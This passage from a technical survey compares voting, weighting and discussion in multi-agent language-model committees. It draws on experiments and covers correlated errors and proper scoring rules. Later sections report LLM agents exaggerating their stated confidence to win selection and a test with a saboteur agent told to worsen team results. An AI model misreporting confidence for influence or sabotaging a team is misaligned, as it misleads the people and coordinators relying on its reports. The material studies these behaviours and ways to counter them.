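A designer can also show the agents' past results to another language model and let it decide how much to rely on each answer. Yao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Roundtable Policy*, built such a system with models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0, which newer models have since overtaken. It works as follows:

1. Several agents answer practice questions in each subject.
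2. A panel of language models grades every answer from −100 to 100 and states how uncertain each grade is.
3. The system averages the grades into a table with one entry for each agent in each subject.
4. On a new question, an "aggregator" model reads all the agents' answers and the table, then writes the committee's answer.

The table below compares this method with ordinary votes and other methods. The figures are average improvements over the single agents' scores. ScienceEval has questions in nine areas of science and mathematics. In ScienceNarrative, the task is to write research proposals.

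| Method | ScienceEval | ScienceNarrative |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | +5.02% | +2.42% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | +3.73% | +2.75% |
| Debate | +11.03% | +5.09% |
| Mixture-of-Agents | +13.44% | +9.33% |
| Roundtable Policy | +13.01% | +11.04% |

On ScienceEval, weighting votes by confidence did worse than counting them equally. This fits Armstrong's finding that models that state higher confidence can be less accurate.

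Roundtable Policy did much better than either vote, but the track record may not be the reason. Its aggregator can combine the best parts of several answers into a new one, which no vote can do. Mixture-of-Agents, which also has models combine answers but uses no track record, did slightly better than Roundtable Policy on ScienceEval, though it used almost three times as much text.

The best evidence that the track record matters is that results improved steadily as it grew longer. With only one round of practice questions, the committee did worse than the average single agent, so a record that is too short can be worse than none. In biology, the system scored 47.6, below both equal votes (50.9) and the best single model (51.6). Yao and colleagues attribute this to the agents' high uncertainty and disagreement in that subject.

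Language models assigned these scores, and the same kind of panel produced both the track records and the final scores, so the system could have learned which agents those graders tend to score highly. When Yao and colleagues had four other models regrade the answers, Roundtable Policy still came first on ScienceEval with all four. But those four models were very small, and on the research proposals even the original graders' scores agreed only weakly with one another.

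### Can a team recognise and follow its expert?

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents give an expert more influence when they can talk freely. Four agents first answered alone. They then shared their answers and discussed them for four rounds, speaking in random order. Finally, each agent answered again and the majority decided, with ties broken at random. The votes were always equal, so an expert could gain influence only by persuading the others.

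In two tasks, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness, one after a crash on the moon and the other after a fire at sea. In the third, it ranked four candidates for student president, and the facts shared by everyone pointed to the wrong candidate. The teams consisted of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, GPT-4o-mini agents or a mixture. To create an expert, the researchers gave one agent the information needed for a good ranking. In some runs, they also told the team who the expert was. The error is the sum of the distances between each item's place in the team's ranking and its correct place, so lower is better.

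| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

The results from the teams of four experts show that discussion itself did little harm. The losses appeared when three of the four agents lacked the expert's information.

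Pappu and colleagues divide the loss into failure to identify the expert and failure to use the expert's knowledge. Telling the team who the expert is removes the first failure, but this made almost no difference in the two survival tasks, so nearly all the loss there came from not following an expert the team could identify. In the student president task, telling the team removed 1.6 of the 3.5 points of extra error, so failing to identify the expert mattered almost as much as failing to use their knowledge.

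The agents already had instructions to adopt the expert's whole ranking and to change it only for a clear reason. On the moon task, the researchers also used a program to search for better wording. The wording it found, which included advice to copy the expert exactly, reduced the error from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's 13.6 in that test.

Weighting the votes would avoid the problem because it doesn't depend on whether the other agents defer to the expert. A rule that returned the expert's first ranking would have had an error of about 15 on the moon task instead of 25. The designer would have to record that ranking before the discussion, since the experts sometimes changed their minds.

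### Compromise in the conversations

To find out what went wrong, Pappu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, label the turns in about 30 conversations per task, all from teams that knew who the expert was. The labels recorded whether non-experts deferred to the expert or proposed a compromise, and whether the expert held firm or gave way. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels.

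In the moon and student president tasks, teams did worse when non-experts compromised more (correlations with the extra error of 0.55 and 0.69) and better when they deferred more (−0.44 and −0.68). They also did worse when the expert gave way more often (0.58 and 0.61). In one conversation, the expert explained why a heating unit should stay low on the list, and a non-expert then suggested eighth place as a compromise. None of the correlations was significant in the lost-at-sea task.

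The correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors. For example, an expert with a weaker ranking might draw more objections and also leave the team with a worse result. Rankings also make compromise unusually easy, because an item can always be placed between two proposed positions. A yes-or-no question has no middle answer, so the same agents might defer or hold out instead.

### The gaps of 6.3% to 41.1%

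Pappu and colleagues also gave teams of four different models 100 problems from each of five benchmarks. These included GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). The strongest models were from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but the team for MATH-500 had only older, weaker models.

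| Benchmark | Equal vote, no discussion | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44.0% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

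Teams that were told who the expert was fell 3.7% to 24.2% short of the ideal in the last column, which picks a correct agent whenever there is one. They also beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. The paper's conclusion gives the shortfall as 6.3% to 41.1% "even when told who the expert is", but those figures come from the same calculation for teams that were not told.

We shouldn't expect any voting rule to reach that ideal, because the ideal counts lucky guesses as expertise. If four agents guess independently on a question with four options, at least one of them is right 68% of the time. In the five-agent committee, at least one agent is right on 99.7% of medical questions, but the best possible voting rule is right on only 90%, so even a committee with perfect weights would have a gap of 9.8% by this measure.

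The comparison with the best single model also needs care, because the researchers used the answer key to choose the "expert" for each question. They named an agent that had answered correctly or, if none had, the model with the highest overall accuracy. A real designer may know that an agent is good at chemistry, but not that it is right about this question. Anyone who had the name could return that agent's answer and get about the score in the last column. The teams therefore wasted some very good information, most of all on Humanity's Last Exam, where they scored 36% instead of 47.5%.

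The experiment includes no weighted vote, but the first two columns compare equal votes with letting the best model decide alone, which is the most unequal weighting possible. The best model beat the equal vote on all five benchmarks, by 3.5 to 15 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 29%, the other three models 12.5% to 15%, and the equal vote 14%. With only 100 problems per benchmark, small differences are unreliable, but the largest ones are hard to explain by chance. The designer would still have to identify the best model in advance, which would be easy on Humanity's Last Exam and hard on GPQA Diamond, where the top two models were two points apart.

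In another variant, agents could stay out of any round of discussion if they had nothing to add. When the team didn't know which agent was the expert, this raised average accuracy over the five benchmarks from 60.8% to 62.8%. When it did know, the average fell from 68.0% to 65.8%. This variant didn't test letting agents decline to vote.

### Larger teams and saboteurs

Pappu and colleagues repeated the ranking tasks with teams of two, four and eight agents. Larger teams fell further behind the expert in all three tasks. The correlation between team size and extra error ranged from 0.32 to 0.59, and naming the expert didn't remove the effect.

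Each of these teams had one expert, who held half the votes in a team of two but only an eighth in a team of eight. With equal votes, the non-experts in the larger team would probably outvote the expert, so the result doesn't show that size itself is harmful. When every member is about equally competent, Condorcet's theorem predicts that larger teams will be more accurate. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg et al., 2025) found that adding agents raised accuracy in committees whose members were all Llama 3 models with different role descriptions.

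Equal influence may also protect a team from sabotage. In a test on the two survival tasks, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team's result worse. These teams did only slightly worse than teams without a saboteur. The researchers suggest that the agents' tendency to compromise, which wastes an expert's knowledge, also weakens a saboteur's influence.

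That explanation is plausible, but the test can't confirm it. Each condition had only three runs, and no team had both an expert and a saboteur. The other agents could also rank the items fairly well from general knowledge, so they had good reason to reject an obviously bad ranking. A saboteur with a high weight or a convincing claim to expertise would be a harder case.

### Does discussion before the vote help?

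Discussion can spread persuasive mistakes as well as good arguments. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied the usual procedure, in which agents answer separately, read one another's answers, revise their own over several rounds and then vote. According to Pappu and colleagues, that study found that nearly all of the improvement came from the vote rather than the debate. *Voting or Consensus?* reports that accuracy fell with more rounds of discussion before the vote and rose when every agent wrote its own first draft.

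In other experiments, debate sometimes beat an equal vote and sometimes lost to it. With the three small models that Li and colleagues used, debate scored 57.4% on MATH, compared with 71.8% for an equal vote on the agents' first answers. Debate also did worse than the vote on four of the other five benchmarks. In the tests by Pappu and colleagues, debate beat an equal vote without discussion on all five benchmarks, by 4 to 12 points. Their own form of free discussion also beat the vote on all five, and raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 14% to 28%.

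The difference may depend on how unequal the agents are and whether the weaker ones can recognise a better answer. In the Humanity's Last Exam team, GPT-5 was about twice as accurate as any other member but had only a quarter of the vote under equal voting. Discussion led some of the other agents to switch to its answers, which worked like a rough form of weighting. Agents of similar ability gain less from switching answers, and small models may be worse at telling a sound argument from a persuasive one. None of these experiments varies the gap in ability while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation is a guess.

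If the designer has test results, weighting the agents' first answers can be better than discussion. Li and colleagues found that weighted votes beat debate by 19.4 points on MATH, 9.0 on LegalBench and 0.5 on MMLU-Pro. Voting also uses fewer tokens (pieces of text). On ScienceEval, Yao and colleagues measured about 4,800 per task for voting and 14,500 for debate. However, they also found that debate improved scores about twice as much as equal votes did, so the extra tokens may be worthwhile for long written answers.

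### Agents with separate knowledge

The case for weights is strongest when agents know different things, but the experiments hardly test that condition. Ai and colleagues used only general models, and the strong ones had similar accuracy. Li and colleagues included finance and law models but used each committee on one field at a time. Yao and colleagues kept separate records for each subject, but their models were general ones that mostly differed by a few points. The specialists in CAMP, the clinical panel, were one model with different instructions. Zheng and Zhang's specialists differed sharply but were simulated.

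Pappu and colleagues came closest by dividing the expert information among the four agents, so that each had knowledge the others lacked. They compared these teams with a single agent that had all the information, a demanding standard because no team member had all of it. When the team knew who had which information, its error was 110% higher than the single agent's on the moon task, 42% higher on the lost-at-sea task, and 17% higher on the student president task, though the last difference is within the margin of error. The votes were equal here too, so the experiment doesn't show whether weights would have helped.

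A direct test would give each agent its own documents or tools, ask questions from all of their fields, and compare equal votes, votes weighted separately for each field, and the specialist's answer alone. If the agents were as accurate as those in the five-agent committee, about 125 questions would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an equal vote and the specialist's answer. Detecting a one-point gain, like the one on MMLU, would take thousands of questions.

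The test should also include questions that no agent can answer alone. Suppose one agent has a patient's kidney results and another has the safe doses of a drug for each level of kidney function. Neither can tell whether the prescribed dose is safe, and no weighting of their guesses will make up for the missing information. The agents have to share what they know before it makes sense to ask whose answer should count for more.

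## What do shared errors do to equal and weighted votes?

A second agent improves a decision only if it is sometimes right when the first is wrong. If two agents are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of questions. That rises to 10%, the error rate of a single agent, if they always fail on the same questions.

Real agents fall somewhere in between. Suppose every agent gets the same 5% of questions wrong, errs independently on the rest, and is right 90% of the time overall. A majority of three such agents is wrong on 5.8% of questions, compared with 2.8% if all their errors were independent. Adding more agents can bring this closer to 5%, but not below it.

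### The effective number of votes

The correlation between two agents' errors, φ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents are always wrong together. If k agents have an average correlation of φ, their effective number of votes is

k/(1 + (k−1)φ).

The formula comes from survey research, where people from the same neighbourhood often give similar answers. The average of k independent votes has a variance of σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of one vote. A correlation of φ between votes multiplies this by 1 + (k−1)φ. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance. For nine judges with φ = 0.391, it is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. As the committee grows, this number approaches 1/φ, so no committee with this correlation can have more than about 2.6 effective votes.

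Agents' errors can be correlated even when the agents don't communicate. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, point out that one model's repeated answers are independent once the question is fixed. Across questions, the errors in those answers are still correlated because some questions are much harder for the model than others.

The effective number measures how much independent information the votes contain, but it doesn't predict the committee's accuracy. Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key for 20% of their test items to imitate a mistake shared by only some of ten judges. The average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which raised the effective number from 3.4 to 6.0, even though more majority decisions were wrong.

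### Copies of one agent

Copies of one agent always agree, so φ = 1. Suppose a committee has the medical agent, which is right on 90% of medical questions, and three copies of an agent that is right on 60%. Under equal votes, the copies outvote the specialist whenever they disagree with it, so the committee is right on only 60% of these questions.

Log-odds weights prevent this, because the specialist's weight of 2.197 exceeds the three copies' combined weight of 1.216. But weighted voting adds each copy's full weight as if its vote were new evidence, so six copies, with a combined weight of 2.433, outweigh the specialist and lower the committee's accuracy from 90% to 60%.

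Six copies of one outsider all oppose the specialist as often as a single outsider would, on 42% of questions, and are usually wrong when they do. Six independent outsiders have the same combined weight but do no harm, because they rarely all oppose the specialist.

The next table adds an intermediate case, in which the outsiders' errors have a correlation of 0.39. It assumes that all outsiders have the same chance of being right on a given question, that this chance varies between questions and averages 60%, and that the specialist's errors are independent of theirs.

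| Outsiders alongside the specialist | Equal votes | Log-odds weights that assume independence |
|---|---|---|
| Four, independent | 78.6% | 90.0% |
| Four, φ = 0.39 | 68.1% | 90.0% |
| Four copies | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| Six, independent | 79.3% | 90.1% |
| Six, φ = 0.39 | 66.6% | 83.1% |
| Six copies | 60.0% | 60.0% |

In the five-agent committee, shared errors among the outsiders harm equal votes but not weighted ones, because the specialist's vote outweighs those of all four outsiders combined. Shared errors can harm weighted votes too once there are enough outsiders to outvote the specialist.

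The remedy for exact copies is to split one agent's weight among them, so each of six copies would get 0.068 instead of 0.405. For partly correlated agents, a rough correction is to divide each weight by 1 + (m−1)φ, where m is the number of agents in the group. With six outsiders and φ = 0.39, this lowers their combined weight from 2.433 to 0.82, and the specialist again decides alone. The designer has to know which agents are related to apply the correction, and this is harder to know if someone copies an agent deliberately.

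Running one model several times is close to copying its answer. Li and Hai asked each of their 28 models for three answers, with some randomness in the wording. For the typical model, the estimated correlation between the judgments behind these answers was 1.00, and a majority vote of the three lowered the average loss by only 0.001. Fortuna and Bertalanič also show that voting over repeated answers to yes-or-no questions can gain at most 2p(1−p)(1−φ), where p is the model's average accuracy. With p = 60% and φ = 0.9, the gain is at most 4.8 percentage points, however many answers the system collects.

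Discussion among copies of the same model doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of up to 30 agents. On difficult multiple-choice questions, 30 debating copies of a small model produced no more variety in their answers than one agent. Of the changes tested, only mixing models from different families raised the limit on how much independent information a team could provide.

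### Nine judges with about two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli tested a committee of nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations, and in RewardBench, the better of two responses. For the first three datasets, the right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose.

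To estimate how well independent judges would do, Kohli measured how often each model confused one answer with another, separately for questions on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. Kohli then simulated each question 10,000 times, drawing each judge's vote independently from these rates. The table's last column gives the majority's accuracy in that simulation.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Equal votes | Accuracy weights | Correlation-based weights | Best judge | Independent judges |
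|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.4% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 77.7% | 78.4% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 88.7% | 86.2% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 94.1% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the committee's MNLI score only from 72.0% to 72.2% and did not change the rounded scores on the other datasets. Raw accuracy is a poor weight, but better weights would probably have changed little on MNLI, where the judges' accuracies ranged from 64% to 72%. With three possible answers, the optimal weights for independent judges would range from 1.29 to 1.63. When accuracies are this similar, almost any weighting gives nearly the same decisions as an equal vote, including the errors the judges share.

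Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would have been if their errors were independent. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, while a model assuming independent errors predicted fewer than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 questions, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated, which lowered the effective number of judges to 1.94 and the committee's accuracy to 69.2%.

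Some of these shared errors may reflect unclear questions. On 22 of the 51 questions that every judge got wrong, no answer had the support of half the annotators. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, because the judges still had only 2.67 effective votes on questions where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and RewardBench has definite answers. The simulation may also overstate what independent judges could achieve, because human disagreement is an imperfect guide to which questions are hard for models.

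### When models choose the same wrong answer

The optimal weights for questions with several possible answers assume that agents that are wrong often choose different wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

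Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement probably arises because one wrong option is more tempting than the others, which would affect human test-takers too. Whatever the cause, committee members that share an error vote for the same wrong answer.

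Shared errors can make the outsiders' votes harmful in the five-agent committee. With four possible answers, the weights that reach about 92.8% accuracy when wrong answers are spread evenly reach only 89.0% if every agent that is wrong chooses the same wrong answer. The designer would then do better to follow the specialist alone.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found even stronger agreement among 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

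Manrique and colleagues attribute the committee's failure to beat its best member to correlated errors. Unequal ability must also have contributed, because the weakest model was right on only 57.7% of questions and its vote counted as much as the strongest model's. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but they conclude that no way of combining the answers could recover this knowledge without an answer key. The experiment tested only majority voting, though, so it doesn't rule out a gain from weighting the votes.

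The newest models share many errors too. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, about as often as the best single judge.

### Weights that allow for correlation

A designer who knows how the agents' errors are correlated can give less weight to agents that duplicate one another. One method is to choose the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error, as Bates and Granger did for two forecasts. If all agents are equally accurate, these weights are proportional to R⁻¹1, where R⁻¹ is the inverse of the table of correlations between the agents' errors and 1 is a column of ones.

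Suppose agents A and B have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.5 with C. The weights are 26% each for A and B and 47% for C, so the two near-copies together have only slightly more weight than C.

As with forecasts, small errors in the estimated correlations can badly distort the weights. If the estimated correlations with C were 0.54 for A and 0.46 for B, the weights for A, B and C would become 6%, 45% and 49%. With estimates of 0.6 and 0.4, they would be −40%, 80% and 60%, so the committee would count A's vote against the answer A chose.

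Kohli tried weights of this kind, setting them on one group of questions and testing them on another. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points on RewardBench but fell by 2.5 on AlphaNLI. Nine judges have 36 pairwise correlations, and errors in estimating them probably contributed to the loss. Such weights can also favour a weak judge merely because its mistakes are unusual.

Even when the correlations are known exactly, a weighted vote may not be the best rule. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that when judges share hidden influences or affect one another, majority voting can have a higher error rate than the best possible rule. That rule would use the probability of each complete pattern of votes. On a yes-or-no question, five agents can produce 32 patterns and nine can produce 512, so few designers would have enough test questions to estimate every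 probability.

A committee can instead examine the agents' reasons. The system in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* finds where the agents' arguments diverge and has another model compare the evidence for each side. Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, it beat majority voting by about 3.2 points on average. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it found the right answer in 65% of the cases where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right. The agents were small, older models, and arithmetic is easier to check than a medical judgment.

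### Error floors and approval thresholds

Li and Hai calculated how much error remains in an unlimited committee. In their model, each agent's judgment has a part that all agents share and a part of its own, and ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the common part. As the committee grows, the individual parts cancel out but the common part remains. If every agent has accuracy p above one half, the majority's error rate approaches

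Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Li and Hai estimated ρ at between 0.24 and 0.85 for most pairs of open-weight models from different families. In that range, a committee of unlimited size whose agents are each 80% accurate would be wrong between 4% and 18% of the time, compared with 20% for one agent. At ρ = 0.6, about the average, it would be wrong 14% of the time. ρ is the correlation between the agents' underlying judgments, and it is larger than φ, the correlation between their errors. For agents with 80% accuracy, a ρ of 0.6 corresponds to a φ of about 0.37, close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured on MNLI.

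Shared errors also affect how many approvals a committee should require. Li and Hai's cost-based threshold, described earlier, lowered the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50. Accounting for the measured correlations lowered it further, to 50.77. Considering costs produced 82% of the total improvement and needs less data than considering correlations, so a designer should set the costs first.

The correlations still led to a different threshold in 41% of cases, partly because agents may share more errors on bad proposals than on good ones. When they do, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that a proposal is good than approval by all but one agent.

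For example, suppose nine agents each independently approve 75% of good proposals. One bad proposal in ten contains a trap that makes every agent approve it, and each agent independently approves 20% of the other bad proposals. If good and bad proposals are equally common, a proposal with eight approvals is almost certainly good, but one with nine has only a 43% chance of being good. No weighted vote with positive weights can accept the proposal with eight approvals and reject the one with nine. The example is extreme, and a designer would need strong evidence of such traps before rejecting unanimous approvals.

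The correlations were also difficult to estimate. In 77% of cases, a committee's table of estimates was mathematically impossible, so Li and Hai had to adjust it before use. The improvement of 1.73 points from modelling correlation was still statistically significant on questions they hadn't used for the estimates.

### Do specialists make more independent errors?

Training agents on different data should make their errors less alike, and the clearest evidence comes from image recognition. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 models. Errors were most alike when models differed only in the random starting point of training. Changing the architecture made them less alike, and changing the training data had the largest effect. Two models with accuracies of 76.5% and 75.5%, trained on different data by different methods, reached 83.4% when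 combined.

Some of these models had specialised without anyone assigning them a field. One was better at recognising man-made objects and another at scenes from nature. Each tended to be more confident on the images that only it classified correctly. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined the models' calibrated confidences because two equal votes would have tied whenever the models disagreed.

Training agents on different data doesn't always help. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on parts of one dataset did no better together than a single model trained on all of it. Giving each agent a slice of the same data could therefore reduce accuracy more than the added independence improves it.

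*Specialists Outperform Generalists in Ensemble Classification* (2021) calculates that three specialists could reach 89% accuracy together, while three generalists with the same individual accuracy would reach 78%. It defines specialists by how their confidence varies between questions. The calculation assumes that the confidences are independent, so it does not show whether specialists actually make independent errors.

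Most of the evidence on language models concerns general models from different families, and it is mixed. In Kohli's committee, pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, but the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Li and Hai found no clear family effect after accounting for ability and type of task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found no clear family effect when small models estimated quantities. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers amounted to 1.65 effective votes.

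Combining models of different ability can reduce the correlation between their errors without making the committee more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open models. On RewardBench, a committee of six leading and five small models had 3.83 effective votes, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The committee of three leading models had only 1.41 effective votes, but its majority was right 93.3% of the time. The small models made more independent errors, but they also made many more errors.

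Kohli leaves open whether specialist fine-tuning would help. In the Colombian results, the stronger models led in nearly every area of law, so there is little sign that general models specialise by themselves. Five agents fine-tuned from one base model might share most of their errors outside their own fields, because there they would all be relying on what the base model had learned. Giving agents separate documents or tools seems more likely to produce independent errors, though none of these experiments tests that.

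A designer can check this with the test questions that set the weights, if all five agents answer them. In Kohli's data, estimates of the effective number of votes settled after about 200 to 300 questions. The designer would need a separate test for each field, because agents that make different mistakes about medicine may still make the same ones about law.

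## Will agents report their confidence honestly when it buys them influence?

An agent that claims 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time may have misjudged its competence, or it may believe 60% and report 90%. A designer can correct an honest misjudgement by comparing past claims with results, as described earlier. This works less well if the agent chooses its claims for their effect on the committee. It has a reason to do that if higher claims give it more influence and it benefits from influence, for example because customers pay its developer for every answer used, or because its training rewarded answers that a coordinator selected.

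### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule grades an agent by comparing the probability it reported with what turned out to be true. Some rules reward exaggeration. Suppose an agent's score is its stated probability when it is right and 1 minus that probability when it is wrong. If it believes it has a 60% chance of being right, an honest report scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while a claim of 100% scores 0.6.

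Under a proper scoring rule, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, which can be written as

S = 1 − (r − y)²,

where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent that believes its chance of being right is q expects

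q[1 − (1−r)²] + (1−q)[1 − r²] = 1 − q(1−q) − (r−q)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals q. Misreporting by d therefore lowers the expected score by d², whatever the agent believes. The agent with a 60% chance expects a score of 0.76 if it reports 60% and 0.67 if it reports 90%.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes the general pattern behind all such rules. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in q, the agent's actual confidence that its answer is right. A report of 90% earns 0.99 if the answer is right and 0.19 if it is wrong, which gives the line 0.19 + 0.8q. The expected scores of honest reports form the curve 1 − q(1−q). The line touches this curve at q = 90% and lies below it everywhere else, so 90% is the best report only for an agent that believes it. Any convex curve gives a proper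 score in this way.

The logarithmic score, which is the log loss described earlier with its sign reversed, is also strictly proper. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score above, which never falls below zero. An agent that claims 99% and is wrong scores −4.6, and the score for a wrong answer falls without limit as the claim approaches 100%.

### When a small exaggeration wins a place

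These guarantees hold only if the score is the agent's whole reward. In Boutilier's example, a mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. A forecaster who gains from the booking may overstate the chance of rain even if the mayor pays for accuracy.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, work out when exaggeration pays. Suppose a coordinator uses only the agents with the highest stated confidence, and a place is worth b to an agent. An agent that would miss the cut-off with an honest report can win a place by exaggerating by d. It gains b and loses ηd² in expected Brier score, where η is the weight on the score, so exaggeration pays whenever

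b > ηd².

With η = 1 and d = 0.1, any benefit above 0.01 makes exaggerating worthwhile. The agent gets the whole benefit as soon as it crosses the cut-off, while the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny. A larger η narrows the range of worthwhile exaggerations but never eliminates it. If a place is worth 1, exaggerations of less than 10 percentage points are still worthwhile at η = 100, as are those of less than one point at η = 10,000.

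Suppose the five-agent committee lets the agent with the highest stated confidence decide. If all five are honest, the medical agent decides every medical question and the committee is right 90% of the time. A non-medical agent has to overstate its confidence by just over 30 percentage points to take over the decision, which carries a penalty of about 0.09η. If deciding is worth more to that agent than the penalty, accuracy can fall to 60%. The medical agent could exaggerate too to keep the decision, but once several agents claim 100%, their stated confidence no longer identifies the specialist.

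A rule without a cut-off distorts the reports less. If the benefit of influence rises in proportion to the report, reaching b at 100%, an agent's best report is q + b/(2η). With b = 0.01 and η = 1, every agent exaggerates by half a percentage point, compared with up to ten points under the cut-off. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) note in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that a designer who knows this shift can subtract it, because under the Brier score it is the same for every agent. Log-odds weights would produce uneven shifts, since they rise more and more steeply as stated confidence approaches 100%.

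### What language models did

Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models exaggerate in this way. For each of 200 web-search queries, six agents offered material and the coordinator used the two with the highest stated confidence. The agents ran on two small Qwen models and the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers fixed each agent's material and initial confidence, then asked for its final confidence under three sets of payoffs. They measured how much confidence changed relative to the condition without payoffs.

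| Payoffs described to the agent | Change in stated confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cut-off | Average distance from initial confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0.185 |
| Benefit from selection | +0.218 | 95.8% | 0.387 |
| Benefit from selection and a Brier score | +0.070 | 51.6% | 0.225 |

The proper score removed about two thirds of the inflation, but about half of the agents that started below the cut-off still crossed it. The models' answers also changed by 0.185 on average when they were asked again without payoffs, so much of the remaining distance in the last row may be ordinary variation.

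The score was unlikely to prevent exaggeration in this experiment. Selection was worth 1 and the score had a weight of 1, so crossing the cut-off raised an agent's payoff at any distance short of 100 points, and an agent that maximised its payoff would always have crossed. When Zhou and colleagues gave the models a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report, 75.3% crossed under the same score. The models' restraint without the tool may therefore have come partly from failing to work out which report had the highest payoff.

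Better knowledge of one's own competence doesn't prevent misreporting. In a separate simulation, a program chose the most profitable report for each agent. DeepSeek had by far the most accurate beliefs, but under the Brier score its reports were the furthest from them. The average gap was 0.668, compared with about 0.2 for the Qwen models. Zhou and colleagues caution that this gap partly reflects how far each model's beliefs were from the cut-off, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek is more inclined to deceive.

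### Paying agents so that influence is worth nothing

Boutilier's solution is to cancel the agent's stake in the decision. If the forecaster gains 50 dollars when the mayor books the hall, the mayor can charge the forecaster 50 dollars whenever that happens. Only the proper score then depends on the forecast, so honesty is again the best policy. Zhou and colleagues call this compensated proper scoring. Their own method, audited pivot scoring, has four parts:

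- Compensation: the system subtracts the benefit of selection from the agent's payment.
- Random audits: the system checks each agent's contribution with a probability ε that it fixes before seeing the reports, whether or not it selected the agent. It divides any payment that depends on the result by ε, so with 30% audits an audited agent gets 3.33 times the usual amount and the average stays the same.
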